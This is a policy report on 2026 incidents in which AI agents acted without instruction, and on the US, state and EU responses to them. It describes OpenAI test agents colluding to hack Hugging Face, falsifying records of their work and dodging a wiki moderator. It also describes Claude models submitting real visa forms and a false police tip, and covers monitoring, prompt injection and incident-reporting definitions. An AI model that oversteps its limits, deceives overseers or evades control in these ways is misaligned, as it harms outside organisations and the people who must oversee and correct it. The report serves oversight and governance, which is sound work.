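| German wiki | May | A moderator of the wiki, in June | Early September |
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | July |
| UK test of Claude Mythos 5 | July | The UK AI Security Institute | 4 August |
| Visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, in late September | 9 October |

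In the cases with the longest delays, the developer did not know what its own agents had done. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed the January break-in. The company found it later while gathering records for METR, then searched a broader set of about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A rule giving companies a few days to report what they find would not have revealed the January break-in any sooner, because someone first had to find it in the records.

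OpenAI knew about the wiki case for weeks without disclosing it. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and others, and had disclosed it the following day. It had classified the wiki case as "misalignment", meaning behaviour that a developer did not want from its model, and said it had disclosed similar behaviour before.

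Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The software developer Simon Willison, who quotes both accounts, doubted that there was a cover-up because the evidence was on dozens of public websites. That is a good argument against a deliberate plan, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's silence. Altman admitted in September that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

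Even the prompt disclosure about Hugging Face was incomplete. OpenAI did not disclose the four accounts until 28 July or the break-in to its own systems until 5 August, and the public learned how many agents had taken part only when METR published its report on 26 August.

AI companies faced little legal pressure to improve how they disclosed these incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events". OpenAI was preparing a voluntary disclosure framework for such incidents, but Johnston thought it would have limits.

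### Attacks that people directed

In November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report on how AI is changing cyberattacks. It summarises two attacks as examples, and human attackers were responsible for both. In February an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack, getting into devices with stolen passwords. In June investigators found that attackers had built a laboratory in which AI agents tested malicious software against security products, looked for new techniques in published research and reported the results.

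GAO describes a trend towards agents that carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. The agents in the June laboratory also did much on their own, but unlike those at Hugging Face, they did what their operators wanted.

The remedies also differ. The February attack succeeded against devices with weak passwords and no two-factor authentication, which their owners could have fixed. Owners can take the same precautions against a stray agent, but only the developer can decide whether to give that agent internet access during a test. GAO's experts named one problem that applies to both kinds of attack, which is that organisations share too little data about them.

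### Whether the cases are signs of a takeover

OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed that AI agents have attacked real systems without being told to, and The Next Web mentions a Meta model that hacked a company during a safety test. Nearly all the successful break-ins happened during hacking exercises, where testers had asked for an attack on some target and, in the Claude cases, had switched off the usual safeguards. Much less evidence is available about the agents that ordinary customers use, but agents also overstepped during everyday web tasks, in the cases of the visa forms and the police tip.

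An AI takeover of the kind Trump denied would require agents that can keep going after people try to stop them, and none of these incidents amounts to that. Axios reported in its July article on Anthropic that the models in both companies' incidents seemed to be trying to finish their assigned tests and had no independent goals. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score. They depended on computers that OpenAI controlled, and the attack faded once their runs ended and Hugging Face shut them out.

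Several security experts blame the Hugging Face attack on people failing at basic security, according to The Decoder. The Next Web argues that, across the industry, the test sites where developers deliberately remove a model's restraints are less well controlled than anyone had assumed. On this view, better test sites would solve most of the problem.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, disagrees. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one people get. Platformer reported that the investigation had changed her understanding of the attack, because more agents had taken part than anyone had known and some had volunteered to end their runs early to benefit others. She described the incident as "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of unintended behaviour. Other experts told Defense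 One that future attacks could make July's seem minor, and Amodei has expressed the same fear about more capable groups of agents.

The case for her view rests on how the agents pursued their goal. Hundreds of them organised themselves, looked for ways to falsify records and went ahead with something they had recognised as wrong. An AI takeover would require all of these behaviours, and the agents showed them when their only aim was to pass a test. That modest motive is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that will break into a company for a better score might do worse for a bigger prize. The agents also made backup pages on the German wiki, in a small attempt to get around a person who was trying to stop them.

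Better test sites would have prevented most of the harm so far, but the UK replay suggests that they would not solve the whole problem, because Claude Mythos 5 attacked as often when told that its victim was real. However, another Anthropic model stopped when it identified where it was, and the UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less. The newer models also more often described their situation as a test, which makes the improvement harder to interpret, because a model may behave better when it detects a test.

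The evidence from Hugging Face is not enough to determine how far such agents would go. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances and how their behaviour arose in training. Someone would most need those two answers to judge whether what happened in July was an early sign of a takeover or an accident that better engineering can prevent.

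## The Super Intelligence Force: its members, mandate and divisions

Before the public knew about any of these attacks, the federal government had arranged to examine new AI models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to share early versions of their models with the government before releasing them, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, leads the evaluations of the models' capabilities and security, and companies take part voluntarily. By early October the government had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google this way, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

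### The June order

Also in May, Trump nearly signed an executive order on reviewing AI models. PBS reported that he cancelled the Oval Office signing, planned for 21 May in front of technology executives, because he disliked the text. He reportedly changed his mind after phone calls from David Sacks, his former "AI czar", and other industry figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

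Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, lists two notable changes from the May draft. The Secretary of Commerce joined the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, and the government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of up to 90. Some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days.

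Before the May draft, some administration officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". The FDA must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. Both versions rule out compulsory licensing, as Tech Policy Press points out, so the comparison fitted neither. Judging by the known changes, the dispute in May was mostly about how long a voluntary review should last.

Under the White House order, several agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", chosen jointly by the developer and the government.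 The partners get early access partly to improve the security of critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the handover to partners, which may come well before the public gets the model, although Mitchell describes them as a review before release. The order gives Commerce only a consulting role in this framework, although the reviews Curi describes run within that department.

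Much of the rest of the order deals with defence against hackers. Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse through which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators could find software flaws and coordinate repairs. He also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

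The order would probably have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face. The NSA's test measures how well a model can hack, not whether it will attack a company nobody told it to attack, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The 30 days also come just before a developer shares a model with partners, whereas the agents escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests. Still, Trump had signed a policy on AI risks more than three months before his hoax posts. In the order's opening section he rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and in the next paragraph he writes that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations".

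### The September accord

The 29 September accord consists of promises by companies. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, but neither company signed, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft had already agreed to the Commerce reviews in May, so its missing signature doesn't mean it rejects all outside checks.

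Drawing on reports by Semafor and Politico, Stan writes that Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft. The idea grew out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Huang helped gather support among the other guests. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. The companies therefore largely wrote their own obligations. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and that the industry might do more.

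Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
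- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The passage on unintended hacking covers what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face and what Claude did in Anthropic's tests. Trump signed the document containing it 15 days after he called the warnings of an AI takeover a hoax.

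The accord contains no penalties, timetable or new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

Amodei got part of what he had asked for in his essay. The outside auditor resembles the embedded evaluators he proposed, but he wanted them to have almost the same access as employees and wanted governments to require them. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. After the lunch, Amodei said that the technology had "very real risks" and that people were still discussing how to address them. Trump had promised earlier that day never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

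Outside experts disagreed about relying on companies to police themselves. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical. He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. His objection is the hardest for the signatories to answer because the accord lets each company decide how much speed to give up for safety.

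Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, and other officials believe the accord is stronger than it seems. According to Curi, they argue that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to those of traditional government oversight. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors, so a company could face lawsuits or an official investigation if it assured investors that its controls on agents worked after an auditor had warned its board that they were failing.

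This incentive is real but has gaps. Securities law protects people who buy shares, but a company such as Hugging Face usually needs protection for a different reason. A developer could also admit to its investors that its controls were weak and carry on. A signatory that never hired an auditor would have no damaging audit report to hide.

### The leaders and their instructions

On the day of the accord, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he named four leaders for the task force he had announced in September. The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead...* (2026). Carter adds that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott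 Bessent belong to it.

| Official | Main post | Part in the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair; joint head of the group on the September accord |
| Emil Michael | Defence undersecretary and the Pentagon's chief technology officer | Vice chair; builds the reporting system for AI developers |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | One of the four leaders |
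| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | One of the four leaders; consults industries |
| JD Vance | Vice President | Member |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury Secretary | Member |
| Sean Cairncross | National Cyber Director | Joint head of the group on the September accord |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Receives the task force's reports, as Trump does |

The leaders come from different parts of the government. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies, and Curi writes that people expect him to bring similar order to AI policy. Ferguson's commission protects consumers and enforces competition law. Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran, runs the federal government's personnel office. None of the four leads the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

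In his October post, Trump wrote that the task force would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in Super Intelligence and would protect the interests of all Americans. It would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and providers of critical infrastructure. On 19 September he had given it a narrower purpose, which was to look for wrongdoing.

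### What the task force can do

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on Thursday 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The charter started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI, which ends on about 12 February 2027 if counted from that day. Kupor told Curi that it was too early to know what the group would recommend to Trump, but it might suggest dividing AI regulation among several federal agencies.

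The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It therefore cannot issue regulations, fine a company or block the release of a model, but it can bring agencies together, collect information and advise the President.

Its members keep the powers of their own offices, though. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against companies that deceive consumers. Ferguson could in principle use that power against a company that signed the September accord and publicly promised safety controls but never set them up.

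*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". Companies have good reason to listen to officials who can influence defence contracts or open investigations. But the task force cannot punish companies itself, so any formal punishment for ignoring the warning would have to come from an agency using existing law.

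The first meeting included no discussion of new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg. The members did agree to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. It will cover three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning technology that people can use for both peaceful and harmful purposes
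- "model control and accountability"

The third subject is the closest to rogue agents. "Control" seems to refer to whether developers can keep their agents within set limits, and "accountability" to who answers for the damage when they can't. The advisers could examine both without considering a takeover, for example by studying how companies isolate their tests from the internet. The report therefore suggests that the government takes loss of control seriously as a practical problem, but it is weak evidence that officials accept the warnings Trump rejected.

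The task force has also divided up its work. Clayton and Cairncross run the group on the September accord, which contains the companies' promises. Michael is building a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Kupor said he would first consult people in energy, manufacturing, security and financial services. His list overlaps with the critical industries that members discussed on 12 November, the 28th day of the 120.

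In early December, with more than two months of the 120 days left, Frances Townsend argued that the task force had a chance to strengthen national security. RealClearPolitics listed her opinion article as *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026).

### The divisions over regulation

Trump assigned the task force to coordinate officials who disagree about how far the government should oversee AI. Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes to encourage some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews at Commerce. Sacks and Michael are wary of new regulation and of a slowdown in AI development because they fear either could reduce competition among frontier developers. Karpf had a similar suspicion about Amodei's proposals.

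Vance seems closer to Sacks and Michael. On the day of the accord, he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). However, the reviews that Bessent and Wiles support also depend on companies' cooperation.

The factions' known policy positions are closer than Curi's description of them as "fiercely divided" suggests. The June order rules out compulsory licensing, and the oversight Curi attributes to Bessent and Wiles is voluntary. In practice, the factions seem to disagree about how much the government should ask of companies and whether it should later turn some requests into law. Even a small difference can matter to a developer, as the dispute over 14, 30 or 90 days of access showed.

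Both sides can influence the result. Wiles receives the task force's reports, and Bessent is a member and runs the department Trump put in charge of the June order's clearinghouse. Michael is a vice chair. Sacks was not among the four leaders Trump named, but he reportedly helped stop the May order with a phone call, so he may be able to influence the task force without a seat on it.

Kupor argues against fixed rules because AI is changing quickly. He told Curi that the worst thing the government could do would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build regulations on it, because those regulations would have unintended consequences. He also thought that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately. The events of the summer give his argument some support, since a legislator writing detailed rules for AI tests in 2025 would have been unlikely to foresee hundreds of agents organising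 an attack on a message board.

The argument is strongest against detailed technical rules, such as a list of security settings that every test must use. It is much weaker against a duty to report escaped agents, which can stay the same as agents change. Congress can also write a general requirement into law and let an agency update the details. Kupor allowed for something like this when he suggested that agencies might divide up the regulation of AI. He is therefore objecting to fixing rules too early, which leaves open how much the government should eventually require.

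He also played down the disagreements inside the administration, saying "There is no daylight between the president and anyone else" and "we need to win". This is believable as a description of the shared goal, since nobody in either faction is known to want China to overtake the United States. Kupor said Trump had told the group to keep America ahead while finding a safe path forward.

The claim is hard to accept as a description of policy. In the same interview, Kupor said that people had "different views and that's totally fine". In May, the administration had prepared an order and invited executives to watch Trump sign it before he rejected the text. Either his officials had misjudged what he would accept, or he had changed his mind after outsiders called him. In both cases, he disagreed to some extent with the people who had drafted it.

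Michael, a sceptic of regulation, is in charge of the task force's most direct response to rogue agents. He might design a weak reporting system to spare companies trouble, though the concerns Curi describes are about slower development and less competition, and reporting an incident does little to cause either. He might even want the system to work well, since good information about incidents could weaken the case for stricter rules.

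Trust may be a bigger difficulty. Michael is a senior official at the Pentagon, which had tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and Anthropic is one of the companies that would have to report their own failures to him. If a developer expects an official to use its reports against it, it has a reason to describe each incident as narrowly as it can.

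## How AI developers are to report incidents to the government

The task force's leaders made their first demand of AI developers on Friday 9 October, six days before they held an official meeting. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had filed visa applications on the department's website. The leaders' statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full, said AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm, and work with the owners of affected systems to prevent a repeat. The leaders also expected companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. They told Anthropic to be open at once with the public and the organisations its models had affected, and to help anyone who had been harmed.

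The leaders did not define "incident", name an office to receive reports or say how soon "immediately" meant. Anthropic had discovered its incidents in late September, so it took at least a week to tell the department. In the same statement, the leaders warned all companies against "delayed notification", though they did not say outright that Anthropic had taken too long.

### Whether the demand is legally binding

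The leaders wrote, "This notification and remediation process is not optional." Curi and colleagues called it a mandate and a break with an approach that had been voluntary "at least in name". *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relayed the Axios story for the Turkish news agency Anadolu and also described the process as mandatory. Both articles report that the leaders specified no penalties.

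A company normally has a legal duty to report something only if a statute, regulation, court order or contract requires it. The leaders cited no statute or regulation. They mentioned a "memorandum of understanding" with frontier developers, almost certainly the September accord, which is a weak basis for a mandate. Semafor still described the accord as nonbinding in December, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Only six companies signed it, but the leaders addressed their demand to every AI company. The controls that the signatories promised also produce reports for a company's own board, not for the government.

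No federal law clearly requires companies to report escaped agents, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank. The October demand is therefore best understood as a strongly worded official request. Journalists who called it mandatory were repeating the leaders' description, but a company that ignored it would probably not have broken federal law.

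The demand still mattered politically. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described it as a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies. The companies must also deal with the same officials on other matters, from defence contracts to competition law.

On 3 December the Justice Department gave developers another reason to take incidents seriously. Federal prosecutors will use new guidance to judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use SI, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Officials emphasised controls on agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing. Prosecutors usually consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it and what penalty to seek. But they can only prosecute a crime, and an agent's escape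 may not be one. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal law on hacking requires proof that the attacker intentionally entered a computer without authorisation. That is hard to show when the agent acted by itself.

### Michael's early-warning process

The early-warning process that the task force assigned to Emil Michael on 15 October should cover breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, Stan reported. It would therefore include cases where a model misbehaves, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

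Early warnings are useful partly because developers make similar mistakes. After OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public in July, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had missed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). Anthropic began reviewing its own test records that month. If OpenAI had warned other companies in June, when its agents broke into its own systems, they could have started looking several weeks sooner.

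By 12 November Michael had described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, but neither Reuters nor Constantin reported that the task force had adopted any. Such standards would not necessarily be legally binding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes many of the federal government's technical standards, mostly publishes documents that are voluntary unless a law or contract requires companies to follow them.

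NIST had started work on the subject before the summer's accidents. On 14 May it held a workshop on managing AI incidents, with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. Its bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announces a report on the results and traces the work to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. NIST's plans include updating its general guidelines on responding to cyberattacks and finding better ways to share information about incidents.

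NIST also wants to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. Suppose a bank rents a model from a frontier developer, builds an agent around it and loses control of the agent. The bank has records of what the agent did, while the developer knows more about how the model behaves and may have seen the same fault with other customers. If only one of them were told to report, the government could miss what the other knows about the cause.

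On 3 December, the task force's leaders and AI executives agreed to set deadlines for the accord's four main goals. Companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire. An auditor might find incidents that a company had overlooked, but the deadline is part of the nonbinding accord.

### The guidance of 16 October

NIST, the NSA and CISA published the most detailed federal advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the day after the task force's meeting. NIST's contribution came from the Commerce Department office that reviews new AI models, which now has "Super Intelligence" (SI) in its name. The agencies describe all ten practices as voluntary, but the NSA (2026) said in a press release four days after publication that they "strongly encourage" every organisation using SI to adopt them.

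The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They add that the practices may also suit organisations that put such agents to work. They sort the practices into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors themselves. |
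| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

Much of the advice on preparation fits the summer's incidents closely. The agencies recommend limiting agents to intended channels of communication, and OpenAI's agents had organised their attack on an unapproved message board. They also recommend a strict list of permitted network connections where possible, which would probably have kept Anthropic's model away from the live visa form. They advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses often, and to rehearse what they would do if an agent escaped. They also advise developers to give outsiders a way to report incidents to them, which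 could have helped the moderator who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki.

Detection may be the hardest stage. Federal agencies warn developers not to rely only on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier developers were doing almost exactly that, because their tests produce more data than researchers can read. Many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. If so, companies may have missed most of the incidents they are now supposed to report.

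For the response stage, the agencies want developers to have a policy for when to take a model or a test offline. They also want senior executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to hear about the risks before deciding. This would make it harder for an executive who approved a restart to claim later that the engineers hadn't disclosed the problem.

### Whom to tell, when and with what information

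The agencies name three audiences for a report: the people or organisations affected, the government and the public. For the government, they provide channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Unless Michael builds on the agencies' work, his process could become a separate channel, and a developer might have to report the same escape twice.

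Hoefer gives the fullest account of the information developers should prepare. They should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. They should then look for the root cause, write a report on what happened and strengthen their controls before the agents run again. The logs are especially important because METR found that some agents at OpenAI had tried to falsify records of their own work.

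Hoefer also shows that a delay can be measured in several ways. Anthropic's model sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. The police complained that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about it. As with the January break-in, only an earlier or more thorough search of the company's records would have prevented most of the delay.

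Two other cases show why the agencies treat affected parties and the public as separate audiences. After OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached a statistics website run by Australia's public health insurer, Medicare, it waited a month before notifying the Australian government by email to a general public inbox. It later apologised for waiting until its internal investigation was complete. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta cite both cases to argue that companies now decide for themselves how, when and what to report.

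A delay may be partly justified, since an early report can be wrong. Anthropic's first search missed its January break-in, so a full account written in July would have been incomplete. A company can avoid this problem by sending a short warning first and a fuller report later. OpenAI admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings with Australia.

### What counts as an SI control incident

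The agencies define an SI control incident as an occurrence that meets all of these conditions:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise a policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed to define the agent's task or to keep humans in oversight.

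The operator's limits can be implicit, so an incident can qualify even if the company never wrote down that the action was forbidden. The incident also doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. For example, an agent that switches off its own monitoring inside a sealed test could qualify.

The agencies distinguish an SI control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An incident can be both, but an agent could also cause an SI control incident by moving money without authorisation, operating machinery or contacting strangers.

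An SI control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become an incident but created an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of one. For example, testers might discover that they left a sandbox connected to the internet. The agent inside never used the connection, but the next one could use it to escape. Hoefer argues that near-misses can show which controls repeatedly come close to failing, not just what failed in a single accident.

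The NSA's press release gives a looser definition, covering major agent actions that have "real-world impacts" and that the user did not intend. Read literally, this would exclude an escape confined to a company's own test systems, if nobody considered that a real-world impact. It also doesn't mention hostile instructions. The longer definition in the guidance is more precise and so better suited to sorting cases.

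The attack on Hugging Face clearly meets the definition. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on its own exercise, but about 700 of them joined an attack on a company outside the test. Messages on the board drew many of them in, but other agents had posted those messages, and the definition covers agents acting together. The attack was also a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face because it compromised the company's servers.

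Hoefer thinks the visa applications look very much like an SI control incident too. Anthropic's model went outside its task by submitting real forms when it was supposed to fill in a practice one. The incident involved no hacking of either the model or the State Department. The only real doubt is whether 20 incomplete and unprocessed forms are "significant", since the agencies don't give a numerical threshold. They advise organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list a common scoring system among the areas for future work.

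When a thief uses AI and stolen passwords to break into devices, as the attacker in GAO's account did in February, the owners of the devices have suffered a cybersecurity incident and may need to report it. The break-in is not an SI control incident, because the AI is following the instructions of the thief, who is its operator, and the developer has not lost control of an agent.

The last case is an agent hijacked by planted instructions, a technique called prompt injection. An attacker hides commands in a web page or email that the agent will read. The model receives both these commands and its operator's instructions as text, so it may obey the attacker. In a footnote, the agencies treat such actions as instructed and therefore not as the primary cause of an SI control incident. They apply the same reasoning to a model that someone has deliberately built to misbehave when it receives a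 secret signal. In both cases a person directed the agent's actions, even though the operator may have lost control of it in practice.

This distinction makes sense for research because the remedies differ. Developers can protect an agent from planted instructions by screening what it reads, but screening would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. The distinction is less helpful in the first hours of an attack, when a company may not know whether its agent was hijacked. Trying to settle that question first could delay the company's report. Michael's wider process would avoid this problem if it accepted reports of both kinds.

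### The laws in California, New York and the European Union

Some states and the European Union require developers to report certain incidents. Their laws mostly base the reporting threshold on the harm an incident causes or threatens, whereas the federal definition depends on whether the agent broke its operator's limits. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, caused little lasting harm but broke those limits badly.

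| Law | When it applies | Deadline for reporting | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Now | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | From the start of 2027 | 72 hours | Probably below the threshold |
| The EU's AI Act | Now | "Without undue delay" | Unclear, but OpenAI reported it |

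California's law applies to "critical safety incidents". Losing control of a frontier model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but nobody was hurt in July. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents falsified some records, but the falsified entries it found were small trials, which probably don't show such a risk. State officials said the attack did not meet the threshold for compulsory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

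New York shortens the deadline but uses essentially the same definition, as does an Illinois law that also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the definition in any of the three states. A shorter deadline makes no difference when a company doesn't have to report the incident. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing its law to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

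In the EU, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Act's definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The attack on Hugging Face arguably caused none of these. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches also count, which would include the attack, but its interpretation isn't binding.

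OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, even though the EU's duty to report may not have applied. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. An American official could complain about an inadequate report or ask for more, but the task force has no investigative powers of its own. The EU therefore offers the best prospect of compulsory scrutiny in a case like this.

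Nobody can enforce the broad federal definitions, and the enforceable state laws are too narrow to cover the summer's incidents. A single federal duty to report SI control incidents would close that gap, but either Congress or an agency that already has suitable powers would have to create it.

### Criticism of the voluntary approach

Critics object to letting developers decide for themselves whether an agent's action was significant, whether anyone directed it and how severe the result was. OpenAI, for example, classified the German wiki case as misalignment and said nothing about it for weeks. Under the October definition, the case would arguably count as an SI control incident because agents were using the site to trade ways around their restrictions, but OpenAI could still have called it insignificant.

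Outside investigators could check such decisions. The agencies recommend that companies work with independent auditors, but no American rule requires companies to give outsiders access. METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how much outsiders can contribute, but also how far a company can restrict a voluntary inquiry. Johnson reports that critics also ask why Anthropic and OpenAI rely on a small group of little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established cybersecurity firms. Those firms know more about tracing break-ins, though they may know less about why a language model attempted one.

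GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations for state and EU law:

- Include near-misses in compulsory reporting.
- Include incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
- Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
- Specify which data developers must keep.
- Test legal protections that reward early and candid reports.
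- Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The federal agencies' guidance, published four weeks later, covers several of these points. It defines near-misses, includes training and testing, and advises developers to keep evidence. GovAI wants the law to require these things, but the agencies only recommend them. Tracing agents would help most in cases such as the activity at the Justice and Commerce departments, where Transluce could not clearly attribute everything it found to OpenAI.

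Matias and Zhang think that rules focused on frontier developers miss much of the danger. New York defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, which indicate little about how much freedom an agent has or what tools it can use. People can also download some models and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The federal approach has the same weakness, because developers can't report incidents they can't observe.

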